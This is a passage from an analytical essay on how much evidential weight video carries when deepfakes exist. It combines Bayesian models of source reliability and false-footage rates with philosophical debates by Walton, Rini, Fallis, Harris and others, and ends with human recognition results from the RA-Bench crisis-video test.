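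Fear of fakes can also lower r if it leads editors to hold back genuine clips that they can't verify in time. Halving r to 0.25 while f stays at 0.0001 lowers the credence from 83 percent to 71 percent.

### Why perfect fakes don't make all footage worthless

Even a perfect generator produces a fake of this particular punch only if someone wants one. Suppose 1,000 people care about the town's politics, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of faking a punch by the mayor. The chance that at least one of them does is about 0.001, so f can't exceed 0.001 by this route. For a head of state, ten million people might each have the same chance of faking a punch. About ten fakes would then exist, and f would depend only on how likely one of them was to reach the viewer. If a fake were as likely to reach the viewer as real footage, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the clip would be no evidence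 of a punch.

The philosopher Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, reaches a similar view by asking what makes fakes a threat to knowledge. He argues that the threat can arise even when no fake exists. In his example, a genuine video shows a politician using a slur just before an election, and the politician's opponents cancel a planned deepfake because the real video has made it unnecessary. A viewer could still very easily have been fooled. Harris also argues that the mere ability to make fakes doesn't explain the threat, because film studios could fake footage long before deepfakes without undermining trust in video, and people can lie at any time without making all testimony useless. Even perfect software would pose little threat in a society where nobody wanted to deceive.

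Harris settles on the propensity of convincing fakes to appear in a given environment, which depends on who is able and motivated to insert or remove them. A false-footage rate is a propensity in this sense, since it is a chance rather than a count of existing fakes. This propensity explains his observation that a video of a politician using a slur is under more threat than one of the same politician uttering a platitude. Both are equally easy to fake, but hardly anyone would bother to fake the platitude.

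Automation is the obvious challenge to this argument. Harris imagines a future in which most online content comes from systems that generate fakes regardless of subject. He replies that even people who want only to spread confusion would do better with emotional material of general interest, so footage of unremarkable people doing unremarkable things should remain comparatively safe to trust. That seems right for mass distribution, but faking a video to deceive a private target can also be worthwhile. Harris makes an exception for a circle of friends that includes a technically skilled prankster. The same reasoning covers a fraudster who sends a father a fake video of his daughter asking for bail money, since the fraudster has a strong motive to fake pleas that would interest nobody else.

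### When the source is also in doubt

Viewers rarely know f directly. They usually have an opinion about the account that posted the clip, and the clip itself may change that opinion. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, built a model for scientific instruments that fits this situation. A source is either fully reliable, in which case it reports an event exactly when the event happened, or fully unreliable, in which case its reports have no connection with the facts. The viewer doesn't know which. With h as the prior for the event, ρ as the chance that the source is reliable, and a as the chance that an unreliable source would show this event, their formula becomes:

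credence = h(ρ + a(1 − ρ)) ÷ (hρ + a(1 − ρ))

This is the earlier formula with f = a(1 − ρ) and r = ρ + a(1 − ρ). Suppose h = 0.001, ρ = 0.9, and an unreliable account would post a mayor's punch half the time, so a = 0.5. Out of 100,000 meetings, the mayor throws a punch at 100. The account is reliable at 90 of these and shows the punch. It is unreliable at the other 10 and happens to show a punch at 5 of them. At the 99,900 peaceful meetings, the account is unreliable 9,990 times and shows a punch 4,995 times. Of the resulting 5,090 clips, the punch is real in 95 (1.9 percent) and the account is reliable in 90 (1.8 percent).

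The same calculation therefore lowers trust in the source from 90 percent to 1.8 percent and raises credence in the event from 0.1 percent to 1.9 percent. The two final figures are nearly equal because a reliable source shows only real punches. The small gap comes from the five real punches that an unreliable account showed by luck.

| Chance that an unreliable source shows this event, a | Credence in the event | Trust in the source afterwards |
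|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 47% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 99% |

Here a is the probability that an account would show a given event if it were making videos up. When a equals the event's prior probability of 0.001, trust in the account stays at 90 percent. When a is smaller, the surprising clip raises trust. An account that depends on outrage has a high a for punches. A birdwatcher's account has a very low one, because a birdwatcher inventing videos would be far more likely to invent a rare owl. Someone judging a clip can ask what the account would be likely to show if it were making things up.

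The model also shows how to avoid the common mistake of counting an event's low prior twice. In the row where a is 0.01, a viewer who sees the punch might lower their trust in the account from 90 percent to 47 percent because the claim is so surprising, and then ask how much to believe a surprising claim from a source with 47 percent trust. Putting 0.47 back into the formula gives a credence of 8 percent. The correct answer is 47 percent, because the viewer already used the low prior when lowering their trust in the account.

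McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, separates two reasons why a report can be improbable. If a neighbour says she met a woman called June walking a collie called Daisy, her report is improbable only because it is so specific, and it shouldn't affect anyone's trust in her. If Daisy is an elephant, the report describes a kind of event much rarer than the alternatives, and trust should fall. But a report can still make an event much more probable even when trust in the witness falls. In one of McGrew's examples, a witness who tells the truth three times in four contradicts an earlier witness about the winning ticket in a draw of 100. Trust in the second witness's report drops from 0.75 to 0.43, while the credence that her ticket won rises from 1 in 396 to the same 0.43.

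McGrew objects that a reliable source in Bovens and Hartmann's model never errs, so an honest but fallible witness counts as unreliable, and the model treats her as if she spoke at random. She also objects that a single number, a, has to represent both the range of false stories available and the character of the person telling them. The first objection applies to video, because someone who sincerely shares an old clip with the wrong date is neither infallible nor random. A viewer can partly avoid this problem by treating ρ as the probability that this particular clip is accurate, but must then consider the poster's likely mistakes and motives when estimating a.

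A motive to lie weakens a report, as with Laplace's witness who had money on ticket 79. McGrew works out the reverse case, in which a witness speaks against her own interest. In the example, a woman must announce the winner of a 100-ticket draw, and her brother has threatened to harm her unless she names his ticket. If she names another ticket, the credence that it won is 0.83. By the same reasoning, a clip of the mayor's punch deserves more belief when his own campaign manager posts it than when his opponent does, even if the files are identical.

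### From the scene to the claim

People usually care about more than what the camera saw. A clip may show a minister accepting an envelope, while the accusation is that he took a bribe. Bovens and Hartmann's full model includes this extra step. Write m for the chance that such a scene would occur if the accusation is true and n for the chance that it would occur if the accusation is false:

credence = h(mρ + a(1 − ρ)) ÷ ((hm + (1 − h)n)ρ + a(1 − ρ))

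Suppose the prior probability that the minister is taking bribes is 0.01. The chance that he would accept an envelope like this is 50 percent if he is taking bribes and 1 percent if he isn't, since innocent people also accept envelopes. With complete trust in the source (ρ = 1), the credence in bribery is 34 percent. With ρ at 0.9 and a at 0.01, it is 31 percent. Removing all doubt about the video would therefore raise the credence by only three points, and finding out what was in the envelope would be far more informative.

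*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) takes a similar approach to examining files. It starts with one bounded claim about a file's hidden history, such as that a model generated it, and assesses how each available signal changes confidence in that claim. It rejects a universal trust score because a detector's result may be strong enough to justify reviewing a clip but far too weak to support a public accusation. A valid provenance record can support a claim about who has handled a file without establishing that the depicted event occurred. In the notation above, such a record can raise ρ but does not change m or n.

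### Learning about a source from what it posts

Other models let a viewer hold a wider range of views about how reliable a source is. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares Bovens and Hartmann's model with one by the philosopher Erik Olsson. In Olsson's model, the viewer spreads belief over every degree of reliability, from always right, through random, to always wrong. A source that is always wrong is useful, because the viewer can believe the opposite of what it reports.

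Olsson's model has no counterpart to a. It treats each claim as a yes-or-no question with only one way to be wrong, as in Laplace's urn of black and white balls. This suits a medical test better than a birdwatcher's account, which can be wrong in many ways. In the model, a source with an average reliability of 0.9 raises a prior of 0.1 percent to only 0.9 percent, whatever the source's habits.

Merdes and colleagues also point out that judging reports one at a time can lead to error. Suppose a viewer starts with the average trust of two-thirds that they use, and the same source shows the mayor's punch in three separate clips. If the viewer updates both credence and trust after each clip, credence in the punch rises from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent after the first. The second clip barely changes it, because trust has fallen to about one half. Trust then slips below one half, so the third clip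 counts as evidence against the punch and credence drops to 0.13 percent. A viewer who weighs all three clips together, starting from the same trust and credence, reaches 0.4 percent. The step-by-step method fails because belief in the event and belief in the source depend on each other once a report arrives, and carrying them forward as two separate numbers loses that connection. Only the joint calculation follows Bayes' rule, but it requires remembering everything the source has posted, which Merdes and colleagues regard as unrealistic.

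They then tested the step-by-step versions in simulations. A simulated agent received ten true-or-false reports about a claim from one source and estimated both whether the claim was true and how reliable the source was. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of 21 levels of real reliability and 21 base rates (how often such claims are true). Agents that kept revising their trust were hardly more accurate than an agent whose trust was fixed at 0.66. When agents had no information beyond the reports, neither model could identify a consistent liar. Agents given the base rate estimated reliability better but gained little accuracy overall. These simulations are much simpler than a social media feed, and the reports concerned a single claim rather than a stream of rare events. Even so, the results suggest that viewers learn little about an account by checking whether its clips match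 what they already believe, and would do better to look up which of its past clips turned out to be genuine.

People revise their trust in this way to some extent. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), volunteers read short claims from sources such as a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Some claims were expected, such as that plenty of fluids help a severe cough, and others were unexpected, such as that valium does. Among 131 people recruited largely through a Swedish university, an unexpected claim lowered the source's reliability rating by about 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and an expected one raised it by about 0.45. In a repeat of the experiment with 79 people on an online work platform, expected claims again raised the rating, but unexpected ones lowered it by only 0.2 points, too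 little to distinguish from no effect.

In companion experiments, participants rated how convincing a claim was before and after learning who had made it. A reliable source raised the rating by about two points, while an unreliable source lowered it by 0.7 points in one experiment and 1.7 in the other. Collins and colleagues note that the drop fits Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's, in which a source is at worst uninformative. But some of the materials gave the source a motive as well as a bad reputation, such as a drug addict recommending valium, so participants may have been responding to the motive.

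A clip should lower a viewer's credence in an event below its prior only if the source would be more likely to show the event when it hadn't happened than when it had. A propaganda channel that would post a massacre video whether or not there had been a massacre gives no information either way, so a viewer should ignore the video rather than conclude from it that there was no massacre.

### Several clips

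In the example of the mayor's punch with f at 0.01, one clip justifies a credence of 4.8 percent. A second clip whose errors are independent of the first clip's multiplies the odds by another 50 and raises the credence to 71 percent. A third such clip raises it above 99 percent. This calculation assumes the chance of a second false clip is still only 0.01 once a first one exists. If someone faked the first clip, the chance that the same person would fake another may be much higher.

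| Chance of a second clip if the first is false | Likelihood ratio of the second clip | Credence after both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 2.7% |

If r is 0.5, a real punch produces a second clip half the time. A second clip then adds no evidence if whoever faked the first would also produce a second half the time, and it counts against the punch if forgers nearly always supply a second angle. But when one person films a real event, others often film it too, which raises the chance of a second real clip and makes it stronger evidence for the event.

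Trust in the sources recovers as independent accounts agree. In Bovens and Hartmann's model with h = 0.001, ρ = 0.9 and a = 0.5, the first clip cuts trust in its poster from 90 percent to 1.8 percent. A matching clip from an independent account raises that trust to 25 percent, a third clip to 83 percent and a fourth to 94 percent. Jens Koed Madsen and his co-authors describe this path as U-shaped. A viewer who permanently wrote off the first account would have to ignore the matching clips that followed.

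Bovens and Hartmann prove that, in their model, a second report from the same source supports a claim more than a report from a new source does whenever (1 − a)(1 − ρ) is greater than one half. This happens when the source is probably unreliable but an unreliable source would be unlikely to give this report. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and a is 0.001. A single clip of the punch gives a credence of 10 percent. A second clip from a different account of the same kind raises it to 93 percent, while a second from the same account raises it to 99 percent, because two identical reports show that the source probably isn't choosing at random.

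That reasoning works for a faulty thermometer but not for a forger. The theorem assumes that an unreliable source chooses each report independently, but someone who has faked a clip of a punch has good reason to show the same punch again. If an unreliable account would repeat its story half the time, two clips from the same account bring the credence to only 18 percent. The usual preference for separate sources is therefore sound when the concern is deliberate fabrication.

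More evidence from one source can lower belief when each clip shows something different. Suppose an account campaigning against a minister posts a clip of him taking an envelope, then another of him taking a set of car keys. The prior for corruption is 0.1, and the chance that the account is reliable is 0.5. A reliable account would post each scene with a chance of 0.3 if he is corrupt and 0.01 if he isn't, while an unreliable one would post each with a chance of 0.8 whether or not he is corrupt. The envelope clip raises the credence in corruption from 10 percent to 13 percent, and the keys clip then lowers it to 11 percent. The credence falls because a reliable account would seldom have both clips even if the minister were corrupt, while an unreliable account would probably post both.

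### Footage that ought to exist

The examples so far are set in a small meeting where half of all punches leave no trace online. If the mayor had instead punched someone at a rally in a crowded square, many people would have filmed it, so a single clip would be suspicious. Suppose each person with a phone has a 5 percent chance of producing a clip that reaches a viewer who goes looking for one. With 200 phones, the viewer would expect around ten clips after a real punch, and the chance of finding exactly one is about 0.0004.

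Let the chance of a lone false clip be 0.01, as before, and the prior 0.001.

| Phones in the square | Chance of exactly one clip if the punch happened | Likelihood ratio of a lone clip | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.38 | 38 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 3.1 | 0.3% |
| 200 | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0.004% |

In the last row, finding one clip leaves the viewer less confident that the punch happened than before anyone mentioned it, because the other expected clips are missing. Finding no clip would have lowered the credence much further. The calculation holds only if the viewer searched properly, since seeing one clip in a recommendation feed doesn't show how many exist. It also treats the phones as independent, which they are not if police cleared the square, the network failed or everyone was facing the stage. Ten minutes after a real punch there may well be only one clip, so whether more appear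 over the next few hours is further evidence.

A missing provenance record can similarly count as evidence, with a weight that depends on how many genuine recordings carry one. Suppose forgers never produce a valid record, and the clip of the mayor's punch has f at 0.0001 and a credence of 83 percent. If one genuine recording in ten carries a record, learning that this clip has none lowers the credence to 82 percent. If nine in ten do, it lowers the credence to 33 percent. The relevant proportion is for the phones at that meeting, and it could be close to zero in a town where most people own older phones, even if most new cameras sign their files.

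## Philosophical arguments about what recordings can prove

Models built on the capture rate r and the false-footage rate f treat a video as another fallible report. Many philosophers have considered recordings better evidence than reports, because watching a recording of an event is closer to seeing the event than to hearing about it. If they are right, synthetic video could change both the kind of evidence a recording provides and its strength.

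### Seeing through photographs

In 1984 the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that people literally see things through photographs, much as they see them through a telescope. He imagined an explorer who returns from the jungle with pictures of a dinosaur. If the explorer was hallucinating and the pictures are sketches, they show the hallucinated animal, because he drew what he believed he saw. A camera would have recorded whatever was in front of it. Walton reasoned that looking at a photograph is a way of seeing because what the photograph shows depends on the scene rather than on the photographer's beliefs, and ordinary sight depends on the scene in the same way.

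Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, uses Looty, a Pekingese that belonged to Queen Victoria, to show how odd the conclusion sounds. On Walton's view, people who look at an 1865 photograph of Looty see the dog herself, though she is long dead, while people who look at an 1861 oil portrait of her see only a picture. Rini notes that Walton wasn't making a claim about knowledge, although many of his readers replied as if he had been.

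In 2004, Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin argued that people don't see through photographs, because seeing a dog normally gives a person some idea of where the dog is and a photograph of a dog doesn't. They called photographs "spatially agnostic informants", which carry information about how something looks but not about where it is. A photograph carries this information because the scene it shows is more probable given the photograph than without it. A careful drawing can carry information too, but people trust photographs more because they believe that photographs as a class carry it reliably.

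A viewer can't use either account to determine whether a particular clip is authentic. Walton's describes the link between a real photograph and its subject, but a viewer can't tell by looking whether that link exists. The accounts do differ on how fakes affect recordings as evidence. On Walton's, a recording either lets people see an event or doesn't, so widespread fakes threaten to move recordings into a lower class of evidence. On the other, recordings carry information, and fakes reduce the amount by a little or a lot.

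### A check on what people say

Rini takes up a version of the first view, from the philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor. He holds that photographs give people perceptual knowledge, while paintings give them only the kind of knowledge they get from testimony, since they have to trust the painter. In a Berlin museum Rini saw an 1857 painting of a Greek temple in Sicily that she had visited, and something about it looked wrong. A photograph settled the matter, because the painter had shown the temple from an impossible angle to improve the composition. She thinks that video has the same authority over speech, and builds an argument on it:

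1. People depend on testimony for most of what they know about public events, and this is reasonable partly because speakers have a motive to be sincere and competent.
2. Recordings strengthen that motive. They expose false testimony afterwards, and the possibility of a recording deters people from giving it.
3. Recordings can do this only while people give them more authority than testimony.
4. Repeated public disputes over possible deepfakes will reduce recordings to the level of testimony.

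Regina Rini argues that recordings now serve as an "epistemic backstop", a last check on other sources of knowledge. She concludes that deepfakes will make it less reasonable to believe strangers, even when no video is involved.

She gives good evidence that recordings correct false testimony. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, and resigned within weeks of handing over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to obstruct the FBI. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter's arm, saying that no camera present had caught it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles that showed him doing it.

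The evidence for deterrence is thinner. Rini suspects that false testimony has declined since recording became widespread, but she offers no figures, and Nixon lied about conversations that his own machine had taped. The effect of doubt about video on deterrence also depends on how much doubt there is. Suppose an official would gain 10 units of whatever she values by lying and lose 100 if exposed, and the chance that someone recorded the event is 0.2. If people would certainly believe the recording, her expected loss is 20, so lying isn't worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile only when the chance that people would believe the recording falls below one half, so mild doubt wouldn't change her decision but heavy doubt would.

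The third premise is also open to challenge. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, suggests that different sources of testimony may already check one another, so recordings need no special status. Babbage's calculation supports him, since independent witnesses can outweigh a very low prior even if none of them is authoritative. A passer-by's video can therefore correct a minister's account even if people treat it only as the passer-by's testimony, as long as the passer-by has no part in the dispute. If the only video comes from the minister's opponent, it can't correct the account in this way.

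For the fourth premise, Rini has to explain why decades of Photoshop didn't already cause the collapse. One of her answers is that people could check photographs against video. When a strange picture of Joe Biden and his wife's finger circulated in 2019, a journalist looked for the video. Video itself has no comparable check. Another answer is that faking video took too long. When the campaign challenged reporters to produce footage in 2016, the videos were convincing because nobody could have faked two angles overnight. Rini wrote in 2020 that machine learning would remove this assurance, and current generators have largely done so. Whether viewers have stopped giving recordings special authority is a question for experiments.

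### How much information a video carries

Fallis, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), needs no special class of perceptual evidence. His argument starts from an idea in the work of the philosopher Brian Skyrms, that a signal carries information by changing probabilities. For a signal R and a state of the world S, Skyrms's measure is:

information in favour of S = log₂ (P(S given R) ÷ P(S))

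Skyrms measures information in bits. A signal that doubles the probability of a state S carries one bit in favour of S, and a signal that makes S less probable has a negative value for S. To find the signal's overall information, he averages the values for all possible states, weighting each by its probability after the signal.

Fallis argues that deepfakes raise f, so videos carry less information and people learn less about the world from them. Harris explains the idea with the coral snake, whose coloured bands warn predators that it is venomous. Some harmless king snakes have similar bands, and the more of them there are, the less the bands reveal about whether a snake is venomous.

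Skyrms's measure can be applied to the clip of the mayor's punch, with a prior of 0.001 and an r of 0.5. The last column gives the figures for an everyday event with a prior of 0.5 and the same r.

| False-footage rate, f | Credence in the punch | Bits in favour of the punch | Bits overall | Bits overall, everyday event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 98% | 9.9 | 9.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 33% | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.98 |
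| 0.01 | 4.8% | 5.6 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, for instance, the clip raises the probability of a punch from 0.001 to about 0.048, a factor of 47.7, and log₂ 47.7 is 5.6. The average is only 0.20 because most of its weight falls on the possibility that there was no punch, whose probability the clip barely changes.

When f rises a thousandfold, from the first row to the third, the clip of the punch loses 98 percent of its overall information and the everyday clip loses only 14 percent. Fallis's conclusion is therefore right for surprising footage but too broad for video in general. The loss also depends on the viewer, because someone who can recognise fakes loses no information when fakes multiply, just as a snake expert who can tell the two species apart loses none when king snakes multiply.

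Atencia-Linares and Artiga, in *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves*, reply with a fuller account of animal signalling. They accept that deepfakes may raise the chance of a false positive, but argue that the resulting threat to knowledge may still be negligible. The snakes help to show why a signal can remain useful despite many false positives. Suppose a venomous bite harms a hawk as much as missing a hundred meals. The hawk does better to avoid every banded snake as long as more than about one in a hundred is venomous, so the bands are still a useful warning even if nine in ten banded snakes are harmless.

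Some footage works in the same way. A clip of floodwater rushing towards a village is a good reason to climb a hill even at 5 percent credence that the flood is real, because a needless climb does little harm. A clip of a minister taking a bribe would not justify dismissing him at the same credence. The reply is strongest where acting on a false alarm does little harm, which is seldom true of surprising accusations.

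Mimicry also has a natural limit, because predators would learn to ignore the bands if harmless snakes greatly outnumbered venomous ones. Harris (2021), in *Video on demand*, notes a similar limit on deepfakes, since each person's video evidence becomes less persuasive when technology lets everyone produce it. This restrains forgers only by reducing trust in video generally, which also hurts people with genuine recordings.

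### Real videos among fakes

Philosophers have long argued about a driver called Henry, who points out a barn to his son. Henry happens to have picked the only real barn in an area full of façades. Many people feel that he doesn't know it is a barn, even though his belief is true and his eyesight is good. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, adapts the case to a hospital. A hacker has added false tumours to every scan in a batch except one. A radiologist happens to open that one and correctly concludes that it shows no tumour.

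Duncan Pritchard, whose theory Matthews is testing, explains both cases with a condition called safety. A person knows something only if the same way of forming the belief wouldn't have led to a false belief in any very similar situation. Henry could easily have pointed at a façade, and the radiologist could easily have opened another scan, so neither has knowledge.

Matthews then supposes that the batch contains only one fake. An error is now improbable, but Pritchard measures the closeness of a situation by its similarity to the actual one, not by its probability. He does this to explain why someone with one ticket in a huge lottery doesn't know before the draw that it will lose. It almost certainly will, but a win would take only a few numbered balls falling differently. Opening the one fake scan would also take only a small change, so on Pritchard's theory the radiologist still lacks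 knowledge. Because the internet already contains some sophisticated deepfakes, the theory also implies that viewers gain no knowledge from authentic online videos. Matthews thinks that people depend too heavily on video to accept this, and suggests a theory by John Greco as an alternative. It requires a belief formed in this way to be true in almost all, but not necessarily all, of the relevant situations, so the radiologist lacks knowledge when most of the scans are fake and has it when only one is.

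Even if one fake in a batch can undermine belief in the rest, it doesn't follow that one fake on the internet can do the same. Harris points out that fake barn fronts threaten beliefs about barns but not about the tractors nearby. He also imagines a billionaire who fills sealed underground bunkers with fake barns, which wouldn't threaten the beliefs of a driver on the surface. Similarly, one deepfake of a film star doesn't make it easy to be wrong about a mayor. Even on Pritchard's strict theory, a belief is unsafe only if a convincing fake of that sort of event could easily have reached that viewer.

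Pritchard and Greco could also agree about how strongly to believe. If one scan in a thousand is fake and the radiologist can't tell which, her credence that the scan in front of her is authentic should be 0.999. They disagree about whether her belief counts as knowledge. Intuitions don't settle the question, since some people in studies that Matthews cites said that Henry does know. Matthews hopes that more realistic cases will produce firmer agreement, but reports no study of them.

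### Photography's history of fakes

Habgood-Coote thinks that the choice between perception and testimony leaves out a third possibility. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who design, make and maintain thermometers to do it properly, rather than trusting any one person. He argues that recordings work the same way, and that people gain knowledge from news photographs because photographers and editors follow shared rules and punish those who break them. Deepfakes break these rules, as do misleading edits and false captions, so on his view they lower the value of recordings without changing its nature.

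He argues from history that photography has survived this before. In 1869, after a photographer sold pictures of ghosts made by exposing the same plate more than once, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later Eugène Appert sold pictures of atrocities by supporters of the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that had just fallen. He had posed actors, pasted the heads of real Communards onto their bodies, and labelled the scenes with dates and names. A historian writing in the 1930s still took them for real photographs of staged events. In 1898 film-makers used toy boats to depict naval battles in the Spanish-American War. Newspapers of the period routinely altered photographs before printing them.

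American newspapers moved away from fakery mainly by changing their standards. In the 1880s "fake" was a neutral word for reporters adding colourful details, but by the late 1890s reporters used it as an insult, and news photographers later did too. Habgood-Coote argues that deepfakes needn't make recordings worthless, because fakery was also widespread in those decades and it is hard to believe that people learned nothing from photographs then.

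This history supports the narrower conclusion that earlier fakery made details unreliable without making it easy for a stranger to invent a whole event. Appert needed a studio, actors and a talent for retouching, and a newspaper artist who improved a picture was often embellishing an event that had really happened. So f for any particular event may have stayed low. The standards also worked on identifiable people with careers. A staff photographer caught faking can lose a job, but an anonymous account can be replaced in minutes. Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) object in *Deepest Fakes* that nobody can enforce a rule against fakes that look exactly like authentic recordings.

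Outside evidence can still expose such a fake, but it may take a long time. Rini recalls that in 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle vouched for two Yorkshire girls' photographs of fairies. Kodak's technicians had refused to certify the photographs but had found no signs of faking. Sixty years later the women admitted that the fairies were cardboard drawings.

Part of Habgood-Coote's case is also out of date. He described most deepfakes as crude and pointed out that a good one needed many images of the target, technical knowledge and often a skilled impersonator. That was fair in 2023, but a typed description is now enough to make a convincing scene. His argument about standards doesn't depend on the quality of fakes, but his confidence that societies can restore those standards partly does, because fewer people had the means to violate them when he wrote.

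### Relying on the source

In *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, Harris begins with a puzzle from the philosopher Barry Stroud. A man wakes up locked in a room full of televisions. He can check whether the pictures agree with one another, but not whether they match the world outside. People who learn about distant events from video are in a milder version of his position, since a forger could generate many clips that agree.

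René Descartes faced a similar problem about the senses in 1641, when he asked how he could know that a powerful demon wasn't deceiving him about everything. He answered that a good God would not allow it. Few philosophers accept that proof, but Harris thinks its structure is useful because it finds a guarantor outside the experience. For video, the guarantor is a trusted source. A clip is strong evidence if it comes from a reputable news organisation and weak evidence if it comes from an unknown account, however realistic it looks. Harris thinks the strength of video evidence always depended on its source, because videos could mislead long before deepfakes.

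The obvious objection is that trusted sources can be fooled or hijacked. Harris concedes this, recalling that in July 2020 hackers used the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than a hundred others to promote a bitcoin scam. But breaking into a trusted account is much harder than making a fake. A more persistent difficulty is that news organisations get much of their footage of sudden events from strangers. An editor deciding whether to broadcast a stranger's clip can't rely on the broadcaster's good name and has to judge the clip on other grounds, though the editor has more time than most viewers and can telephone the person who filmed it.

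Relying on sources also disadvantages people without a reputation. The philosopher Megan Hyska argues that synthetic media reduce people's power to show one another things, leaving them only the power to tell. Until recently, a stranger who played a video of police officers beating a man needed much less trust from the audience than a stranger who only described the beating. Rini adds in a footnote that members of marginalised groups were especially likely to be disbelieved before recording existed, and that phone videos of police violence against Black Americans have helped some of them overcome this.

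Hyska's point holds even if Harris is right about what viewers should believe. Under Harris's rule, a well-known broadcaster can still show an event, because audiences accept its word that the footage is genuine, but an unknown witness with an equally genuine recording can only tell people what happened. A second witness who filmed from another window and has never met the first can restore much of the recording's value as evidence. But some events have only one witness, as is often the case with abuse behind closed doors.

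### Perfect fakes and the evidence of the senses

Diamantis and colleagues, two legal scholars and a philosopher, consider the worst case. They call a fake a "deepest fake" if it costs nothing to make and no procedure that relies on its content alone can distinguish it from an authentic recording. Such fakes, they argue, raise a doubt about video that is in some ways harder to answer than Descartes's doubt about the senses, because the usual answers to Descartes fail:

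- One answer is that people may believe what they seem to see unless they have specific evidence against it, and nobody has any evidence of a demon. There is plenty of evidence that deepfakes exist.
- Another is that a real world explains stable, shared experience more simply than a demon who takes care to keep everything consistent. Forgery has simple explanations, such as money or a lawsuit.
- A third is that beliefs about the world are safe, because a world run by a demon would be very different from this one. A world in which a particular video is fake may be almost the same as this one.

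They add that a demon's illusions would at least be consistent with one another, whereas two perfect videos can contradict each other with nothing in either to show which is false.

The first two replies to Descartes are stronger than Diamantis and colleagues allow. Evidence that deepfakes exist concerns video in general, and it gives much more reason to doubt some clips than others. Forgers need a motive, so forgery is a poor explanation for a clip of an empty car park but a good one for a clip that wins a custody case for the parent who produced it. Their argument is about courtrooms, where both sides have strong motives to deceive. It has force there, but it doesn't extend to everything people watch.

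They also argue that any attempt to check a perfect fake is circular. A perfect fake differs from an authentic recording only in that the event never happened, so proving a recording authentic means proving the event it was supposed to prove. This is a real problem when the disputed detail appears nowhere else. For example, train tickets and two honest bystanders might establish that a quarrel took place on a platform, but only the video shows who pushed first. Still, evidence can support a recording without proving everything in it, as the scaffolding outside the town hall did in the example of the mayor's punch.

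Someone who doubts a video can also visit the platform to check, whereas Descartes couldn't step outside his own experience to test it. The philosopher Matthew Carlson also compares the two kinds of doubt, and thinks their differences suggest ways of dealing with deepfakes. Diamantis and colleagues themselves expect courts to adapt by weighing each recording in its context.

### Disputes that data could settle

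Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same values of p, r and f for every kind of clip. Walton would still disagree with Cohen and Meskin about whether looking at a photograph counts as seeing the thing photographed, and Pritchard and Greco would still disagree about how much risk of error is compatible with knowledge. Part of the dispute between Rini and Habgood-Coote would also remain, over whether recordings ever gave viewers a kind of knowledge that didn't depend on trusting other people. None of these remaining disagreements affects how strongly a person should believe that a particular event happened.

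Fallis would agree with Atencia-Linares and Artiga about the number of bits but could still disagree with them about whether the loss of information matters. That depends on how much viewers would be harmed by believing a false clip or ignoring a true one, which is a practical question rather than one about fakes or knowledge.

Other disagreements depend on facts that nobody in this debate has measured. Rini's argument requires that fear of recordings keeps people honest and that disputes over fakes erode that fear. Habgood-Coote's requires that professional standards influence people who post anonymously. Harris's requires that trusted sources pass on few fakes and that audiences know which sources deserve their trust. The argument by Diamantis and colleagues requires that fakes become both undetectable and common, but better technology leads only to undetectability. Recognition tests can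 measure how close generators are to making undetectable fakes.

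## Tests of whether people and software can recognise synthetic video

The practical importance of the argument about perfect fakes depends on how close current generators are to making them. Recognition tests measure this. Their results are also evidence about the chance that a generated clip passes the checks it meets, which is one part of the false-footage rate, f.

### Crisis clips from nine generators

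Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, built a test called RA-Bench from footage that people might want to fake. They gathered public videos of wars, natural disasters, accidents, political events and health emergencies, cut them into scenes, and kept 1,830 real clips averaging ten seconds. A Google model wrote a description of each clip. The researchers gave that description and the clip's first frame to nine video generators, which each continued the scene. A real clip of a rocket launch, for example, is matched with generated clips that start from the same frame.

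This produced 16,056 clips from four open models and five commercial ones, including ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kling. The commercial companies' filters blocked some requests, but Seedance still returned a clip for about five scenes in six.

Twenty students labelled the clips "real", "uncertain" or "generated", with three students judging each clip. They watched without sound or any hint of the clips' origin. They labelled real clips "real" in 71.9 percent of judgments and "generated" in 22.8 percent. They labelled generated clips "generated" in 60.3 percent and "real" in 33.9 percent.

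Results varied widely between generators. Clips from OmniWeaving, an open model, passed as real in 19.5 percent of judgments, compared with 47.7 percent for Kling and 51.9 percent for Seedance 2.0. The least suspicious student caught 18.8 percent of the generated clips and the most suspicious caught 87.5 percent, while the share of real clips that a student accepted ranged from 13.7 to 93.3 percent. All twenty students did worse on clips from the commercial generators than on clips from the open ones.

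### What "it looks real" is worth

A viewer's verdict is evidence about where a clip came from, so it has its own likelihood ratio. For the verdict "looks real" and the average RA-Bench generator, the ratio is 71.9 ÷ 33.9, or about 2.1. A viewer who starts out 50 percent confident that a clip is authentic and then judges that it looks real should become 68 percent confident. For Seedance 2.0 the ratio is only 1.4, and confidence should rise to 58 percent.

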